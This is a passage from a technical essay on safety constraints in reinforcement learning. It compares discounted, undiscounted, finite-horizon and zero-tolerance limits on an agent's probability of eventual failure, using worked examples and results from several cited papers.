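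$$P(\text{ever unsafe}) \le \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a\,(1-\rho)}.$$

With c = 1, ρ = 0.9, a safe radius of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound guarantees that the system meets the limit from any start within a distance of 1. The bound is loose, so the system may also meet the limit from further away.

The condition can hold when disturbances are proportional to the state, for example when steering errors shrink as a vehicle slows near its target, or when the variance of the noise decays over time. In both cases the disturbances have no maximum size but die away, unlike wind that blows just as hard every year.

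### The charge of conservatism

A permanent limit seems to leave the designer with only bad outcomes. If the agent can safely do nothing, the limit can force it to do nothing for almost all of its existence. If the agent can't safely do nothing, no policy satisfies the limit.

The work-or-shelter agent illustrates the loss in the first case. With a tolerance of 0.1 it can work for 1,000 steps on average in a life of any length. How much reward this costs depends on how much the agent discounts it:

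| Discount factor for reward | Reward from constant work | Reward from 1,053 steps of work, then shelter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0.002% |
| 0.999 | 909 | 624 | 31% |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 950 | 81% |

The short-sighted agent loses almost nothing, because the limit only removes work that it hardly values. For Hipp's insurer, however, impatient shareholders lost the most. The limit is therefore extremely conservative only for some combinations of objective and risk.

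If useful work always carries the same hazard, rewriting the constraint can't remove a large loss. A designer who finds permanent shelter unacceptable has to accept eventual death or find a less dangerous way to work.

The objection is stronger when every option carries some risk. An agent with an unavoidable one-in-a-billion chance of dying each hour lives for about 114,000 years on average. It fails the limit whether the tolerance is 0.1 or 0.99. An agent that dies within the day fails for the same reason, so the limit can't be used to choose between the two.

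### Capping only avoidable death

One reply is to leave unavoidable deaths out of the count. Suppose an outside cause kills the agent with probability u at each step, whatever it does, and the limit applies only to deaths from the agent's own choices. The outside cause then acts like the clock that stops with probability 1−γ at each step, so the probability of an avoidable death is

$$E[(1-u)^{T-1}],$$

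where T is now the step at which the agent's choices would kill it if nothing else did. This is the discounted death probability with γ = 1−u.

The random end time that discounting implies is now a real event, so the limit counts every avoidable death. With u = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the agent may work in 11.1% of steps for as long as it lives. Discounting now has a justification that it lacked when it only made an infeasible control problem feasible, but the discount factor must match the unavoidable risk per step. In the example by Yan and colleagues, the best possible control left a violation probability of 0.0049 per step, so the matching γ would be about 0.995, much higher than the 0.9 they used.

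The reply depends on the agent having no influence over u, the outside hazard. If the agent could raise u from 0.0001 to 0.001, the probability of an avoidable death under constant work would fall from 0.50 to 0.091, and the limit would allow it to work all the time. The agent could therefore take more avoidable risks by exposing itself to outside dangers, which the limit doesn't count. The designer also has to decide which deaths are avoidable, which is difficult when expensive maintenance could prevent some of them.

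A simpler version caps how far the probability of eventual death may exceed the lowest achievable probability. This suits an insurer whose surplus is too low to meet a 10% cap on the probability of ruin even if it pays no dividends. But when the lowest achievable probability is 1, the excess is zero for every policy, so the rule permits them all.

### Falling hazards and long horizons

A designer can also build the finite-sum condition into the rule by requiring the hazard to stay below a falling schedule. The schedule has to suit the available actions. Under a cap of 0.0608/t², the work-or-shelter agent works for only about 49 steps of its life on average, because most of the allowance comes in the first few steps, when it can use at most 0.0001 per step. A cap of 100/(t+1000)² has almost the same sum but spreads it over more steps. The agent then works at nearly every step at first, in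 a quarter of steps around step 1,000, and in one step out of a hundred around step 9,000. It never has to stop working for good, but the share of time it spends working goes to zero.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the work becomes safer over time. If the hazard of working halves every 700 steps, for example because engineers keep fixing faults, the agent can work at every step forever with about a 9.6% chance of eventually dying. Falling hazards are therefore a realistic route to permanent operation. But the designer needs reason to believe the improvement will continue, because a hazard that levels off at any positive value makes eventual death certain.

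A long finite horizon makes the limit feasible when some hazard is unavoidable. With u equal to one in a million, an agent can meet a tolerance of 0.1 for up to about 105,000 steps. A long horizon does little for an agent that can shelter safely. Over a million steps, the work-or-shelter agent on a fixed schedule still gets only 1,053 steps of work, exactly as many as under the permanent limit. Lengthening the horizon only postpones the moment when the agent may take any risk it likes, though a stated horizon at least lets everyone see when the protection ends.

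### Survival first, reward second

The designer can drop the tolerance and tell the agent to maximise its chance of survival, using reward only to break ties. This restricts an agent with a riskless shelter even more than the limit does, because the agent is never allowed to work. When every policy ends in certain death, all policies tie on survival and the agent chooses by reward alone, so it may choose the most dangerous one. To rank such policies by safety, the designer needs a measure that depends on the time of death, such as the probability of surviving a stated period.

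Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that should, in every state, take the action with the highest reward among those that keep its undiscounted failure probability within a threshold. If no action does, it should take the least unsafe one. They find that a straightforward learning algorithm may never settle on a policy.

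In the paper's example, the agent starts between a failure state on its left and a second position on its right. With probability p it moves in the direction it chooses, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. From the second position it reaches its goal with probability 1−p and otherwise returns to the start. Each move carries a penalty of 1, so shorter runs score better, even when they end in failure.

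With p = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, going left now leads to failure with probability 0.89 if the agent plans to go right on every later visit to the start. Going left is quicker and within the threshold, so the algorithm switches to it. But an agent that goes left on every visit fails with probability 0.95, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats. Going left is acceptable only as a single exception. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses recursive constraints to prevent this oscillation.

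If survival means eventually reaching a permanent refuge, there may be no lowest-cost policy among those most likely to arrive, because an agent that can wait at no cost always gains by postponing its final move. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* adds that this can happen even when waiting has a cost. Suppose each step of waiting costs w and the final move costs 1. Waiting one step before moving costs w + β in total, where β is the discount factor. This is less than 1 whenever w is below 1−β, so with β = 0.9, waiting one more step always lowers the total cost if w is below 0.1.

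The paper shows that a nearly optimal policy always exists and how to construct one. The construction first removes every action that lowers the best achievable chance of reaching the target. It then finds the policy with the lowest cost among those that use only the remaining actions, and adds a small probability of taking each remaining action that this policy leaves out. In the example, the agent waits but leaves with a tiny probability at each step.

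The postponement problem doesn't arise when the only constraint is a limit on death and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Policies that reach a refuge later and later approach a policy that never reaches it. But when policies that keep the eventual probability of death within δ approach another policy, that policy also keeps it within δ, so a best policy exists. The problem also disappears if waiting carries any risk, because delay then lowers the chance of reaching the refuge.

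### Zero tolerance

All the differences between discounted and undiscounted limits vanish when the tolerance is zero. For any γ between 0 and 1, every death at a finite time has a positive weight γ^(T−1). The average weight can be zero only if such deaths have probability zero:

$$E[\gamma^{T-1}] = 0 \iff P(T<\infty) = 0.$$

Capping the hazard at zero at every step means the same thing. A finite-horizon constraint with δ = 0 is weaker because it still allows certain death after step N, and Lu and Yi's rule with δ = 0 is weaker for the same reason.

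For the work-or-shelter agent, any positive tolerance on the discounted death probability therefore permits certain death. Only a tolerance of exactly zero prevents death, and it also rules out all work. Repeatedly making the tolerance ten times stricter never gives the same protection as setting it to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that require an agent's total damage in a run to be at most Δ units with probability 1. In the paper's example, one action brings both reward and damage and another ends the run, so the agent should take the damaging action exactly Δ times and then end the run. To do this, it has to remember how much damage it has already suffered. If the only damage is the agent's death, Δ = 0 is the only meaningful choice, because the agent can die only once and a budget of 1 would forbid nothing.

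For each state s and action a, they define the minimal budget k(s,a) that is enough to stay within the rule. It satisfies

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big],$$

where d is 1 if the move from s to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every next state that has a positive probability, so the result depends only on what can happen and ignores how likely it is. A fatal outcome with a probability of one in a trillion excludes an action just as firmly as one with a probability of one half. Under zero tolerance the agent may take an action only if its minimal budget is 0. Such an agent needs no record of past risk, because it has never taken any.

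Castellano and colleagues assume that every run eventually ends, which keeps the total undiscounted reward finite. The search for riskless actions doesn't rely on this assumption, so a designer can also use the search in a system meant to run forever.

Learning such a rule from experience is harder than computing it. A learner needs about 46,000 attempts to have a 99% chance of seeing a fatal outcome that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and no number of successful attempts can rule out an even rarer one. The learner therefore needs another source of knowledge about what is physically possible, such as a bound on the disturbances.

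De Finetti's firm can't meet a zero tolerance for ruin at any surplus, because a long enough run of losses ruins it even if it pays no dividends. The vehicle can meet zero tolerance near its target without giving anything up. Wu and colleagues proved that if a system with a fixed controller, bounded disturbances and a compact safe set has a chance of staying safe forever from some state, then there are states from which it is certain to stay safe forever. So if such a system can meet any tolerance below 1 from some state, it can also meet zero tolerance from some state.
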